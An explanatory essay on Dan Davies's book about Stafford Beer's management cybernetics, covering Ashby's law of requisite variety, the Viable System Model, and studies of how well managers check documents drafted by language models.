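# Dan Davies on Stafford Beer's management cybernetics, AI and institutions

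## Dan Davies, Stafford Beer and the organisation as a decision-maker

Management cybernetics applies the science of control and communication to organisations. The British consultant Stafford Beer developed it between the 1950s and the 1970s. Few managers had heard of it when the economist Dan Davies made it the subject of *The Unaccountability Machine*, published in Britain in April 2024 and in the United States in 2025. Davies uses Beer's theory to explain why companies, markets and governments so often produce results that nobody inside them wanted. He treats an organisation as a system that takes in information and produces decisions, and asks whether it has the capacity to handle the information it receives.

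Davies came to the subject from finance. According to *Dan Davies*, a note by his publisher, Profile Books, he worked as a regulatory economist at the Bank of England and as an analyst for several investment banks, and his career included the LIBOR scandal, in which banks rigged a benchmark interest rate, and the collapse of Anglo Irish Bank. His earlier book *Lying for Money* was about financial fraud. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies recalls that people kept asking him at the time why bankers were not going to jail.

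Davies first planned a book about managers who dodge responsibility. In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he says he changed his mind after about a year of writing. No modern economy could run if individuals personally made and answered for every decision, and in some places, such as a courtroom, people want the official to follow a written rule and ignore his own preferences. Davies therefore needed a way to tell necessary systems from those that merely let people avoid responsibility, and the search led him to Beer. He now writes regularly about Beer in his newsletter, Back of Mind, which has a series called "Beer Tasting Notes". In the newsletter's *middle management is what the other guy does*, he loosely retells a favourite Beer joke that firms which bought computers to automate their existing processes had hired Mozart, Einstein and Galileo and set them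 to memorising the phone book.

### Feedback, regulators and black boxes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the word "cybernetics" to public attention in a 1948 book. He took it from the Greek for steering, as Prospect's *Rise of the Machines* recounts, and his interest grew out of wartime engineering problems. The usual first example is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on if the reading is below a set point. The heating warms the room, which raises the next reading, and the thermostat switches the heating off again. Feedback is a loop like this one, in which the effect of one action returns as information that governs the next. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat, a manager or a government agency. The thermostat works without information about why the room went cold,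 so it responds in the same way to an open window and a frosty night.

Davies thinks everyday usage has spoiled the word "feedback". In offices and on consumer websites, he writes, it now means a message from the people a decision affects to the people who took it, "of a kind which will probably be ignored". A message that is ignored is not feedback in the cybernetic sense, because it has no effect on later decisions.

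W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, turned these ideas into a general theory. In 1948 he built a machine he called the homeostat, which the historian of science Andrew Pickering describes in detail in *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006). It had to keep an electric current within fixed limits while other machines wired to it disturbed the current. Whenever the current strayed too far, a relay tripped a switch that changed the machine's internal resistance to a new value from a table of random numbers, and the switch kept moving until the current settled. The homeostat could return to stability with only 25 settings and no model of what was disturbing it. Ashby offered it as a model of how a brain learns to cope with its surroundings. He is best known for the law of requisite variety, which gives the range of responses a regulator needs.

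Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, also set out the theory of the black box, a system that an observer cannot fully inspect. The observer varies the inputs, records the outputs, and looks for regularities. Davies borrows Beer's scale of clear, muddy and black boxes, which Ed Smith explains in his New Statesman review, *The end of accountability* (2024). A factory machine is a clear box because anyone can learn exactly how it works. A few parts of a muddy box's workings are hidden. With a black box, it is sensible to accept that the full workings will remain unknown and to study the behaviour.

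People also treat things as black boxes simply to save effort. Davies's example in the Salon interview is a treasury secretary who has to finance a deficit. She knows that there is a bond market and that it will supply dollars, and she doesn't need to know how traders buy and sell the bonds. The traders in turn ignore how payments settle between bank accounts, the settlement staff ignore the telecoms network, and the telecoms engineers may not care how anyone generates the electricity. Physically, the whole operation consists of moving electrons along wires, but none of the people making decisions think about electrons. People at each level give instructions to the level below and trust the result. This is efficient, but it depends on information reaching the higher levels when the result is wrong.

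### Stafford Beer

Beer (1926–2002) took up cybernetics while working in industry. Pickering's history of the British cyberneticians, *The Cybernetic Brain*, outlines his career. In 1949, just out of the army, he joined Samuel Fox, a Sheffield subsidiary of United Steel, and set up a group for operational research, the use of mathematics to improve working processes. He read Wiener the following year. By the late 1950s he was running a department of more than seventy scientific staff for United Steel, in a building he named Cybor House. He founded a consulting firm, SIGMA, in 1961 and moved in 1966 to the International Publishing Corporation, then the largest publisher in the world. In 1970, after a boardroom disagreement, he left to work for himself.

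Beer's first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), separated systems that science can in principle describe completely, such as billiards, computers and the movements of the planets, from those he called "exceedingly complex". He gave just three examples of the second kind: the economy, the brain and the company. No amount of data would make a company fully predictable, so its managers had to equip it to adapt to surprises.

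At this stage Beer hoped to build the adaptive part as a machine. Pickering describes a trial at Templeborough Rolling Mills, another United Steel subsidiary, where clerks reduced each day's figures to twelve variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic surroundings. An artificial brain modelled on the homeostat was supposed to balance the two sets, but no such brain existed, so human managers did it instead. Beer looked for a natural system that could do the job and tried, among other things, water fleas that had swallowed iron filings and a tank of pond life, but he never found a way to connect a living system usefully to a factory. He began, then, by trying to take people out of the control of production altogether, which may surprise readers who know him through Davies as a guide to what goes wrong when nobody answers for a decision.

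In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer compared the firm to a human nervous system and derived from the comparison his Viable System Model, an account of the five functions an organisation needs to survive. He was already applying his ideas in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government had brought him in in 1971 to help run the industries it was nationalising. The resulting Project Cybersyn linked state factories by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software compared production figures with their expected range. Abnormal figures went first to the factory's own managers, and to the level above only if those managers failed to correct the problem. In October 1972 the government also used the telex network to keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners. General Pinochet's coup of September 1973 ended the project before the whole system was in operation. Cybersyn is therefore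 weak evidence for or against Beer's theory. The strike showed that fast communication was useful, but a government could have had that without cybernetics, and the regulatory software did not run long enough to show whether it worked.

Kevin Munger (2023), an admirer of Beer, tells this story as a failure in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, while other admirers tend to portray Beer as a prophet whose work a coup cut short. Beer had establishment connections, a lucrative practice, more than 500 invited lectures behind him and a chance to test his ideas on a country. He used up that standing on increasingly radical attacks on the establishment, culminating in *Platform for Change* (1975), a 500-page manifesto printed on paper of four colours. The book was a commercial disaster, and Beer then withdrew to a stone cottage in Wales without running water or a telephone. Munger finds it ironic that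 Beer, who taught that a viable system adapts to shocks without losing its identity, refused to adjust to steady negative feedback, a failing Munger calls "undercorrection".

Munger's ending is bleaker than the facts support. *The Cybernetic Brain* records that Beer was a visiting professor at Manchester's business school until 1993 and then held posts at several other universities. He won prizes from the main societies in his field, and from the mid-1980s he divided his time between Wales and a house in Toronto he shared with the cybernetician Allenna Leonard. But Munger's central point still holds. Beer had every advantage a reformer could want and still did not change how most organisations run, so anyone reviving his ideas has to consider whether some of the fault lay in the ideas or in how he presented them.

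### The organisation as an artificial intelligence

Davies writes that a corporation or a government department is an artificial intelligence that, though not conscious, can take decisions "completely distinct from the intentions of any of the people who compose it". The rest of his case depends on this idea, which appears in the opening passage of Hachette's announcement of *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024).

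One of his examples, as Smith retells it in the New Statesman, is from 1999, when 440 pet squirrels arrived on a flight run by the Dutch airline KLM without the right paperwork and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. After the outcry, KLM expressed "sincere regret" and called the outcome unethical, but maintained that its employees had acted "formally correctly" under government instructions. Presumably no official set out to have hundreds of pets shredded. Somebody wrote a rule about undocumented animals, other people carried it out, and the decision to shred these squirrels came from the combination of the two.

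Philosophers who study group agency have a tidier illustration, sometimes called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a committee of three must close a branch office if it is losing money and has no prospect of improving. Anna thinks both conditions are met and favours closure. Ben agrees that the office is losing money but expects it to improve. Carla doesn't expect it to improve but thinks it breaks even. Ben and Carla therefore want to keep it open. If the committee votes on each condition separately, each passes by two to one, and the office closes against the wishes of two of the three members. If the same people with the same opinions voted directly on closure, the office would stay open, so the outcome depends on the voting procedure.

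This much is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much the phrase "artificial intelligence" adds. In an interview with Nicholas McCay, *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies says that the system has no consciousness and therefore no incentives, but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". That is an undemanding black-box definition, which Ashby's homeostat would meet with its 25 settings. Meeting it does not imply inner experience or cleverness. A reader who prefers to keep the word "intelligence" for reasoning can drop it here and lose little. One can still predict what a ministry or a bank will do from how it has responded before, giving less weight to its mission statement or its chief executive's character. This method can fail when a founder who controls a company imposes his intentions on it directly, or when new leadership breaks an old pattern. But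 Davies writes only that organisations can decide things their members did not intend, and these exceptions do not contradict that.

Davies was also not the first to make the comparison. Beer wrote in 1959 that a company, though not alive, has to behave much like a living organism. More recently, the novelist Charles Stross likened corporations to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one trivial goal at the expense of everything else. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) discusses the analogy. Davies differs from Stross in drawing on Beer's theory, which holds that an organisation pursuing a single number is malfunctioning, because it must attend to many things at once to survive. Much of his book is therefore a history of how so many companies came to look like maximisers.

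### The path not taken

Davies tells the history as three revolutions. In the managerial revolution, control of large companies passed from their owners to salaried professionals. He says in the Salon interview that around the 1970s, writers such as J. K. Galbraith and Herbert Simon could still treat the contest between capitalism and socialism as nearly obsolete, since managers and officials ran things under both. These managers received more information than they could absorb. The cybernetic revolution offered them a theory of that problem, but Davies writes in the book, as quoted in Andrew Curry's review for The Good Men Project, that it "looked as if it was going somewhere interesting but never arrived".

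The neoliberal revolution, which Davies associates above all with the economist Milton Friedman, dealt with overload by throwing most of the information away. A manager who answers only to shareholders can watch the share price and ignore a great deal else. When investors buy a company with borrowed money, its managers' attention narrows further, to whether it can make the payments. Davies believes the buyers of the 1980s intended this as discipline. The same buyers treated middle managers as unnecessary. In Davies's view, those managers were the brains of the firm, who turned events on the ground into something senior executives could act on, and fifty years of cuts removed them while the economy grew more complicated. He puts the breaking point at 2008, when the financial crisis showed that companies and governments could no longer regulate what they had built. He reads the populist movements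 since then as the response of people who correctly sense that nobody is in control and that nobody above them is listening.

Davies's story has a clear mechanism but no measurements. He concedes that nobody can quantify the information in a human system, and he defends the theory by analogy with economics, where demand curves are useful although no one can observe preferences directly. That is a fair defence of the concepts, but it does not support his historical claim. Without some measure of complexity and of the capacity to handle it, nobody can check whether complexity overtook capacity in 2008 rather than 1990, or at all. Smith, in the New Statesman, also doubts that economics deserves so much of the blame. Organisations may have trusted economic models because they already preferred anything that looked scientific to ordinary judgement, in which case their reliance on economics was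 a symptom of that preference.

Cybernetics was only partly abandoned. FAI's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026) describes a movement that faded while its vocabulary passed into economics, computer science, ecology and management theory. McCarthy (2022), in *Yes, okay, sure, but what is Cybernetics?*, likewise finds the practical parts scattered among other disciplines, and adds that management students no longer learn about Beer. The loss Davies describes is therefore narrower, since engineers kept using feedback even as the people who run organisations gave up a general theory of how to run them. The coup in Chile probably explains little of this. The American publisher's description of the book (Chicago Reference, *The Unaccountability Machine*) suggests that Beer's approach might have taken off if he had not lost his biggest client in 1973, but Munger dates the high point of operational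 research, the discipline Beer came from, to about 1970, before the coup.

Reviewers who want management cybernetics revived mostly cite present conditions. Felix Martin, in a Financial Times review that Profile Books' *The Unaccountability Machine* (2025) excerpts, called it an "intriguing road-not-taken in postwar social science" and found Davies persuasive that its time has come in the age of AI. The economist Brad DeLong wrote for Project Syndicate in July 2024 that nothing in human evolution prepared people to live in societies of more than about 150, yet they now depend on markets, bureaucracies and technologies that coordinate eight billion people and that nobody understands. This makes a discipline for studying systems without first understanding their inner workings appealing.

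DeLong was much less impressed by the remedies, and dismissed the book's conclusion as "typical business-school blather". Frances Cairncross, who had never heard of Beer, was cooler still in *Time to Pull the Plug?*, and found the book "somewhat disjointed". The political scientist Henry Farrell took a middle position. In a review that Mill (2024) quotes in *Cybernetics is the science of the polycrisis*, he says that cybernetics gives no very specific answer to how to govern platforms the size of Meta, but makes the problem much easier to see. Davies made a similar case for the theory to Salon. He values it as a language for saying why things do not work, and thinks the usual reason is that someone has given an organisation a problem too complex for it to represent.

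## Variety: matching the complexity of what is managed

Davies's claim that organisations fail when their problems outgrow them depends on a quantity called variety. The variety of a set is the number of elements that an observer can tell apart in it. In one of Ashby's examples, each arm of a two-armed semaphore can take eight positions, which makes 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Variety therefore depends on the observer as well as the thing observed. A clerk at a counter and a minister reading the monthly figures may see very different amounts of variety in the same cases.

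Ashby often measured variety as a logarithm to base 2, in units called bits. A yes-or-no answer has a variety of one bit, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7. Logarithms are useful here because they turn multiplication into addition. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex (3 bits), and his wife can tell their sex but not their breed (1 bit), together they can distinguish 16 kinds (4 bits).

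### Ashby's law

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell holds the outcome of that pairing. A disturbance arrives, then the regulator picks a response. The regulator aims for as few different outcomes as possible, ideally just one. To rule out games that are too easy, Ashby first assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes.

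The proof is short. Suppose the regulator tries to get one particular outcome in as many rows as it can. That outcome appears at most once in each column, so every new row requires a new column. With *c* responses, a single outcome can cover at most *c* disturbances, and *r* disturbances must produce at least *r*/*c* outcomes. In logarithms:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety.

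Consider an invented insurer that receives 12 kinds of claim, for losses of £100, £200 and so on up to £1,200. Head office permits three payments: £200, £600 and £1,000. The outcome is the difference between the payment and the loss. Setting one payment against two different losses always leaves two different differences, so Ashby's condition holds and there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In bits, 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits means four outcomes. The clerks can reach this minimum as follows:

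| Customer's loss | Payment | Payment minus loss |
|---|---|---|
| £100, £200, £300, £400 | £200 | +£100, 0, −£100, −£200 |
| £500, £600, £700, £800 | £600 | +£100, 0, −£100, −£200 |
| £900, £1,000, £1,100, £1,200 | £1,000 | +£100, 0, −£100, −£200 |

Only three of the 12 kinds of customer receive exactly what they lost. That would still be true if the clerks worked harder or if the three amounts were different. Six permitted payments could reduce the number of outcomes to two, and with 12 the clerks could pay everyone correctly.

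Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about what can fit in a rectangular table, so no invention will overturn it. Whether it constrains a particular organisation is a factual matter, because in some tables the same outcome can appear more than once in a column. Ashby showed that if each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log *k*. Suppose the insurer's customers are equally happy with an exact payment and one that is £100 too high, and the other neighbouring differences pair off in the same way. Then *k* is 2, and three payments are enough to reduce the outcomes to two.

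The law also gives only the minimum variety a regulator needs. A regulator with plenty of responses still needs information to choose well among them. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. If a clerk can make any of 12 payments but receives forms that distinguish only three sizes of loss, he can do no better than a clerk with three payments.

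### Attenuation and amplification

The insurer can attack the mismatch from either side. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the decision-maker. If the insurer stops covering the six largest kinds of loss, it faces six kinds of claim with three payments, and the minimum drops to two outcomes. (The customers still suffer the other six kinds of loss, of course, and now have to deal with them on their own.)

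Amplification increases the variety of the responses. Head office could tell local adjusters to pay customers what they lost, and let them inspect the damage and set the amount. One instruction then results in 12 different payments. The extra variety comes from the adjusters, who see things that head office does not. Ashby made the same point about dictators. By the law of requisite variety, he argued, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control was total.

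Some attenuation affects only the paperwork. Suppose the insurer keeps all 12 kinds of claim but introduces a form with three boxes, for small, medium and large losses. Head office's monthly report now lists three kinds of claim, and every claim has received the correct payment for its box. Customers with nine of the 12 kinds of claim still get the wrong amount, but the report no longer shows these errors. Unlike dropping the six largest kinds of claim, introducing the form doesn't change what the insurer has to deal with.

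No manager could work without summaries. If all the claims in a box need the same payment, the form loses nothing that matters to the decision. But a summary causes problems when it lumps together cases that need different treatment.

### Planning offices and content moderators

Davies used this reasoning to explain why it is so hard to build things in rich countries. His March 2025 newsletter post, *cybernetic abundance and its limits*, argues that as a system grows, it has to use a larger share of its resources to stop its parts from getting in each other's way. The regulator's picture of the system ought to grow too. If it doesn't, the people in the planning office reorganise their work to cope, and one of the most effective ways is to replace "how and why" questions with "yes or no" questions. An office that once considered how a town should develop becomes what Davies calls a "permissioning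 authority", and its response to each proposal shrinks to one bit in Ashby's units.

Overload also makes officials more likely to refuse planning permission. Unlike a building, a refusal is easy to reverse later, so an official who has no capacity to think about the future will prefer to keep options open. Davies concludes that "builders" and "blockers" in the political debate are both giving wrong answers to a shortage of planning capacity. The Niskanen Center's *The Problem Factory* similarly attributes infrastructure problems partly to information bottlenecks in the permissioning process, and proposes placing more capacity inside the planning authorities.

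The mechanism is plausible, but a planning office that refuses projects because local voters dislike them would also ask yes-or-no questions and mostly answer no. One way to test between the two explanations would be to give some offices more staff and see whether their questions change. Davies offers no evidence of that kind in his post.

The overload is easier to see in content moderation, which Henry Farrell discussed in his review of Davies's book. The P2P Foundation's *Social Media Content Moderation* reproduces the passage. Farrell starts from the writer Mike Masnick's calculation that a platform making a million moderation decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes 1,000 mistakes daily. Millions of users can interact in an enormous number of ways. Unlike the fixed rows in Ashby's table, the rows a moderator faces keep increasing, because spammers and fraudsters deliberately invent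 new ways to get round the rules.

Platforms began by leaving users to police themselves, but none could keep that up. They can amplify their capacity to moderate, by hiring moderators or investing in machine learning, or attenuate the variety they have to manage, as Meta did when it damped down political discussion on its Threads service. Bluesky and the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers, combine new tools with smaller communities that each set their own rules. Farrell thinks all of these are unhappy outcomes. When Threads blocked a story critical of Meta in 2024, some users suspected censorship. Farrell thinks a spam filter that lagged behind spammers' tricks had wrongly flagged a real article as fake. But he does not think this excuses Meta, because a company that damps down political discussion to make its own job manageable has still made a political decision.

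### Language models as attenuators and amplifiers

In his newsletter, Davies considers the thesis that a really good large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on a large body of text to predict and produce language, is a high-capacity attenuator and amplifier. It can condense a huge report into three bullet points or expand a boss's cryptic remark into a full policy document. Much of a hierarchy's work is summarising information on its way up and elaborating instructions on their way down. If software can do that, the case for having so many layers is much weaker, and very small organisations might take on work that used to need large ones. Davies says he can't decide whether he agrees.

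Farrell covers similar ground in *The Management Singularity*, which Surveilled's *AI and the Management Singularity* (2025) summarises. He expects LLMs to matter in large organisations in the "apparently boring ways" that the filing cabinet and the spreadsheet did, and he lists four uses. They can take over tedious individual tasks, such as putting unstructured information into usable form, and make rough maps of large bodies of knowledge. They can also produce the ritual documents of corporate life, which Farrell compares to prayer wheels, and translate between parts of an organisation that have different goals and vocabularies. Surveilled cautions that people may have to form a judgement in order to write a ritual document such as a management summary, and that the organisation loses this judgement if an LLM writes the document instead.

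Ashby's law is a reason for some caution about the amplifying half of the thesis, because a long document does not necessarily contain more variety than a short one. If the insurer's head office asks an LLM to expand "treat customers fairly" into forty pages, the clerks have more to read but no information about any particular claim. The LLM adds useful variety only if it receives the details of each case and can vary the response to fit them, as the adjusters did. One of Davies's readers pointed out that many large organisations already expand the boss's remarks and shrink them back to three bullet points without AI, and that a firm could use one LLM for each step.

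Managers in a hierarchy make decisions as well as pass on messages. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes Herbert Simon's description of bureaucracies and firms as "vast distributed computers" whose decision processes are substantially decentralised. On that view, a middle manager who settles a problem locally saves the people above from hearing about it at all, whereas an LLM that summarises the problem still leaves them to settle it.

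The sociologist Mark Carrigan has the opposite worry, that LLMs add variety faster than anyone can regulate it. In *The problem of generative AI from a cybernetics perspective*, he observes that a chatbot's replies become more complex as his prompts do, and that there will always be more possible replies than people can predict, assess and control. His example is student essays. Universities could once assume that plagiarised work was less rich than original work, but a disengaged student can now submit an essay richer than anything he would have written himself. Carrigan also doubts that AI companies will restrain their products' variety except to avoid a scandal.

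Farrell, by contrast, has remarked that LLMs tend to select against variety, because they favour the unsurprising answer. The two views are compatible, since an office with a chatbot may produce far more documents that are also more alike. Carrigan's argument needs one qualification, because Ashby's law concerns only differences that affect the outcome. The phrasing of a correct refund letter doesn't matter to the insurer, but if an LLM can make a thousand kinds of mistake about the refund, somebody has to be able to recognise each kind.

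### The most important number

In most of the AI-enabled organisations that people describe, LLMs produce most of the output and a knowledgeable person checks it. This saves time because approving a document is much quicker than writing one, but Davies himself has doubts about relying on a human checker. He thinks checking is a much worse job than writing, because it takes little thought but a great deal of attention. Experience with self-driving cars has shown that people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always fine but occasionally requires them to step in immediately.

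He therefore wants to know how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day for accuracy and sense without his mind wandering. The question reminds him of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", who made his name by working out how many breaks men needed when loading iron. Davies would look for an answer on newspapers' editorial desks and in banks' compliance departments, but he doubts that firms would respect it, because individuals differ, everybody will want to look like a super-supervisor, and companies will persuade themselves that their staff are exceptional. A labourer notices immediately when his legs are tired, but a manager may not realise for a long time that his judgement has failed.

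Davies relays an emailed reply saying that machines are very good at watching something for hours and raising the alarm when it goes out of range. This is true of a temperature or a day's output, and Chile's Cybersyn software was meant to monitor factory figures this way. Such monitoring helps less when an LLM writes a report that is fluent but wrong, because nobody can specify the acceptable range in advance. A second LLM could check the report, but it might miss the same errors, and a manager would still need some reason to trust it.

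### What happened to email and meetings

The best evidence on the attenuation half of the thesis comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers for six months (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Half of them, chosen at random, received Copilot, an LLM-based tool built into their email, documents and video meetings.

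Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from an average of 11.7. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Documents with more than one contributor took about 25% less time to finish, but the estimate for all documents was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Workers did not complete significantly more documents.

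Workers spent about as much time in meetings as before, even though they used Copilot more in video meetings than anywhere else and it could summarise the discussion for them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, covered 56 of the firms and found as many with significant increases in meeting time as with significant decreases. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, but need colleagues to agree to shorter or fewer meetings.

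An LLM can evidently help one person get through the same messages in less time. But the experiment provides little evidence about hierarchy, because firms could buy only 300 licences each, the median participant had just one close colleague with access, and almost no company had yet redesigned its work around AI. The tool was also an early one, much less capable than the models of 2026. Because the researchers measured time without seeing the content of any message, they could not tell whether Copilot's summaries left out something important.

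### How well people check

Researchers have studied Davies's worry about checking as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation Davies describes. In the study, 813 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were identical for all three groups, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

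The managers did poorly under every label. Wiles and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer catches with the share of the reviewer's flags that are correct. A perfect reviewer scores 1. The AI-tool group averaged 0.48, which is what a reviewer would score by catching 48% of the errors with 48% of flags correct, and the other two groups scored almost the same. This is evidence that checking is hard, not that people are especially careless with AI. The result probably understates Davies's problem, because these managers had to stay alert for only 20 minutes and had plenty of errors to find.

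The label mattered only among managers whose organisation charts already list AI agents, who were 23% of the managers in the initial survey. Among them, the "AI employee" label lowered the F1 score by about 0.07 from 0.44, or 16%. It also moved about 9 percentage points of responsibility away from the manager, mostly to the AI system, and raised requests for further review from 50% to about 72%. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported the study for Fortune under a headline that also called human workers "sloppier and lazier". That wording is too strong for a preliminary result in a subgroup, when the full sample showed no significant effect. When a second review was free, 98% of the comparison group asked for one. In a real firm, such requests would pass the checking to somebody else with the same limits.

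How a firm designs the checking also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants verified figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A firm that asks reviewers to fix whatever they reject therefore gives them a reason to approve it. The study also found that people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did.

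Experts may do better on tasks from their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found it under similar conditions found much weaker evidence. This is a good reason not to apply the *Bias in the Loop* results directly to a compliance department. But the managers in Wiles's experiment regularly reviewed the same kind of document in their own jobs and still missed a great deal.

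None of these studies measured the number Davies asked for. That would require following reviewers through whole working days with realistically few errors. Better models may also lower that number. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more it costs to motivate people to stay vigilant for them. But there are also fewer errors to catch. If an LLM gets one document in ten wrong and its reviewer catches half of the mistakes, one document in twenty goes out wrong. If it gets one in a thousand wrong and the reviewer has stopped reading, only one in a thousand goes out wrong. The second arrangement is clearly better for routine letters, but it may not be good enough for a document where a single mistake could ruin the firm.

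## The Viable System Model and the purpose of a system

Ashby's law limits what a regulator can achieve, but it doesn't specify how an organisation should divide up the work of regulating. Beer's answer was the Viable System Model (VSM). *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) defines a viable system as one "capable of independent existence". Beer claimed that every such system, from an organism to a state, has the same five functions, and that together these are necessary and sufficient for it to keep its identity. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) points out that this is a stronger claim than most theories of organisation make, since they offer only necessary conditions for success.

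### Five functions in one orchestra

Davies uses an orchestra to explain the functions, which Beer numbered. Andrew Curry describes the example in his review for The Good Men Project.

System 1 is operations, the parts that do the organisation's work. In an orchestra these are the musicians, and Davies also counts the people who handle bookings and transport.

System 2 coordinates the parts of System 1 so that they don't get in each other's way. In an orchestra, the score and the conductor's beat do this. Without them, the violins might speed up to catch the brass while the brass slowed down to wait for the violins, and the two would keep falling out of time.

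System 3 manages the whole organisation in the present and shares out money and other resources. It can make one part less impressive to improve the whole, as a conductor does when telling the trumpets to play more quietly. Davies writes in *The Unaccountability Machine* that a unit may run itself as long as it doesn't endanger the wider system, for instance by using too much of the budget or the managers' time. Nehrlich, in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, relays the distinction that System 2 is the management everyone agrees is necessary, while System 3 is the management they complain about.

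Because reports from below can be wrong or incomplete, System 3 needs an audit channel that gives it direct access to operations. Schwaninger and Scheef's examples include formal audits, informal conversation and "management by wandering around". An orchestra's manager might drop in on a rehearsal instead of relying on what the section leaders tell her.

System 4 deals with the outside world and the future. In the orchestra, someone has to notice how audiences and repertoire are changing and suggest, say, more works by women or composers of colour. Davies insists that a real System 4 concentrates on parts of the environment that don't yet affect what the organisation is doing, so a marketing department that sells tickets for the current season doesn't qualify.

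System 5 is identity, and it settles conflicts between Systems 3 and 4. For example, the people running an orchestra's current season may want a popular symphony that the players already know, while the people thinking about the next decade want something unfamiliar. Davies says that "it matters what kind of an orchestra this is", because a consistent identity lets an organisation ignore a lot of possibilities. The Aurora Orchestra, which believes that orchestral music is for everyone, sometimes plays familiar pieces without scores to make them fresher, which an orchestra with a different identity might never consider.

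Beer thought System 5 was especially vulnerable when System 4 was weak. Senior executives have usually been promoted from System 3 and feel uncomfortable with no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong in operations, they turn to the problem they understand and never return to their own role. Beer compared the result to a decerebrate cat, which lacks its higher brain and kicks when prodded but cannot plan. Davies's example of a decerebrate organisation is a university, and the New Statesman's reviewer wrote "UK government" in the margin.

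### Units within units

Each part of System 1 is supposed to be a viable system too, with its own five functions. Beer called this recursion and compared it to Russian dolls. An orchestra's string section has its players, its agreed bowings and a leader who balances the sound. If it also looked for new players and decided what it wanted to play, it could probably survive as a string orchestra. The full orchestra may in turn be part of an opera house. Davies's version of System 1 is looser than that of Schwaninger and Scheef, who apply recursion only to units that produce what the organisation exists to produce, which would exclude the transport office.

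Because the model is recursive, each unit can deal with most of its own problems and pass up only the exceptions. A division that can't cope with its surroundings becomes what Davies calls a "problem child", which goes from crisis to crisis and takes up far too much of its managers' time. A parent company can cause this, for example by taking away a subsidiary's sales function or its freedom to invest its own surplus.

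Passing exceptions up one level at a time is too slow for a major shock, and the urgency may be lost as each level summarises the message. Beer therefore added an alarm signal that bypasses the hierarchy. He called it algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Nehrlich gives the example of Toyota's stop cord, which any worker can pull to halt the assembly line. Pulling the cord tells others only that something is wrong and that someone must deal with it now.

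Davies tells a story about the value of crude signals. In the middle of a crisis, someone told him that careful analysts like Davies understood a very complicated system fairly well. The speaker had nevertheless decided to listen to the "mindless bomb-throwers", who had turned out to be closer to right. The story illustrates Davies's point that knowing one part of a system in detail tends to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. But one anecdote doesn't show that panic is a good guide, and an alarm is useless if people raise it every five minutes.

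### What failed in 2008

Davies uses the model to diagnose the 2008 financial crisis. In Nehrlich's summary, the trouble begins in companies that exist to maximise their share price. They have in effect handed System 5 to the market, because nobody inside them weighs the present against the future. System 4 loses its influence, and System 3 optimises for current conditions without restraint. From the mid-1980s to 2007, the economy was stable enough for this to do little visible harm. Companies run this way outperformed those that kept spare capacity, so the approach spread.

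Central banks might have supplied the missing foresight for the financial system as a whole. According to Curry's review, they paid too little attention to the growth of debt, and communication with senior policymakers had weakened. Davies writes that there was "no shortage of warnings", but that none arrived in a form that people could recognise as a reason to act. The failure was therefore partly in System 4 and partly in the channel leading from it. Davies holds that a channel needs enough capacity to carry a message and enough "translation capacity" at each end for people to understand it. No alarm inside the system worked, so the alarm came from an outside event, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which Davies likens to somebody pulling the red emergency handle on a train.

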